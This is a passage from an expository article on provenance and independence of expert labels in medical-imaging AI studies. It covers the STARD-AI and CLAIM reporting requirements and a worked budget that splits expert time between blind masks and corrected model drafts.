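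Another reader costs about as much as the first, and readers with the same training may still share a convention. Researchers seldom measure how much readers vary. Yu, Amini and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* that only two of 14 studies did.

### Provenance and reporting rules

A blind label is useful only if the developer can still tell it is blind. Ionescu and colleagues stored hand-drawn masks, raw model output and corrected drafts as separate categories. This let them reclassify their original comparison as AI-assisted, because it used corrected drafts, and report the blind results separately.

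Their project also shows why the record must cover the labels as well as the models. Corrected output from early versions of the mastoid model became the basis for the right-sided labels in the final dataset. Some of those versions passed no weights to the final model, so a history of the weights alone would have missed their influence. When the model's scores later fell sharply, an audit of the labels and image geometry led the team to rebuild the left-sided data, but they could keep the right-sided work.

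A useful record for each label would show which model version drafted the label, who reviewed it, what the reviewer changed and which later models were trained on it. This lets a developer find every model that a bad label may have affected, although it cannot correct the label. The record will be incomplete if the source model came from a company that does not disclose its training data.

Reporting rules cover part of this. More than 240 people contributed to the STARD-AI guideline, which Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, presented for studies of diagnostic AI. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should report:

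- who annotated the data, and how
- why they chose the reference standard
- whether the people who set the reference could see the tested model's results
- whether they stored the model's outputs for later inspection

The question of whether the experts saw the tested model's results dates from the 2015 version of the guideline, before the additions for AI, and it leaves a gap when one model supplies another's labels. If experts corrected drafts from the source model and the study tests its successor, the authors can truthfully answer that the experts never saw the successor's results. In the CLAIM checklist, Tejani and colleagues come closer to closing this gap by asking authors to describe any automated or semi-automated step in annotating the test set. Both the guideline and the checklist require disclosure, but authors can comply and still use an AI-assisted reference.

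Guidance is plentiful, but compliance is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) identified 16 checklists, position statements and similar documents for AI in medical imaging alone. The European Society of Radiology describes a check of 118 papers, of which 12 included a completed CLAIM checklist and 70 mentioned following it without proof. An item-by-item review confirmed an average of 81% of the claims.

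In the review of heart scans, five of the 14 studies did not report who made the labels, and ten did not report who checked them. Most used public datasets, so the researchers may have relied on the datasets' documentation. That is risky if people can update a public dataset with model-generated labels.

Reviewers can also separate a study's stronger results from its weaker ones. With QUADAS-3, a tool for judging bias in studies of diagnostic tests, they assess each accuracy estimate separately, according to the University of Bristol. A reviewer could therefore accept the skull-base study's blind scores as evidence of accuracy and treat its AI-assisted scores as biased.

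### A labelling budget

A developer can use the time measurements from the skull-base study to estimate how much extra expert time independence requires. At the average times for the sphenoid sinus, 40 hours of expert work would produce either 1,644 corrected drafts or 305 blind masks. The plan below divides the 40 hours between the two.

| Use of expert time | Scans | Minutes per scan | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
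| Blind test masks from two experts | 60 | 15.74 | 15.7 |
| Blind masks for a random audit of the training scans | 50 | 7.87 | 6.6 |
| Corrected drafts for training | 727 | 1.46 | 17.7 |
| Total | | | 40.0 |

The 50 audited scans are among the 727, and a different expert traces each one without seeing the draft. The developer can compare the two masks and then train on the one traced without the draft. The 60 test scans are not used for training.

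The plan provides fewer than half as many training scans as spending all the time on corrections, but it gives the developer a usable estimate of accuracy. With ten blind scans, the 95% confidence interval for the model's mean Dice score against one expert was about ±0.04. If the new scans vary as much, testing on 60 would narrow it to about ±0.017. Testing on 30 instead would give ±0.024 and free enough time to correct another 323 drafts.

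The audit is less precise. If none of the 50 audited drafts has a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on the rate of such errors. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 blind masks and 39 hours, almost the whole budget. Quick blind measurements, like those in the breast MRI study, would probably allow a larger audit, but they would miss errors that don't change the size.

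These times come from one expert and ten scans, and tracing by hand took from 3.4 to 24.9 minutes. A developer should therefore time a few cases before settling on a plan, then adjust it after the first audit. If ten of the 50 corrected drafts leave out the same recess of the sinus, correcting more drafts will mostly repeat that omission. Moving five hours from correcting to blind tracing would replace about 205 corrected drafts with 38 blind masks.
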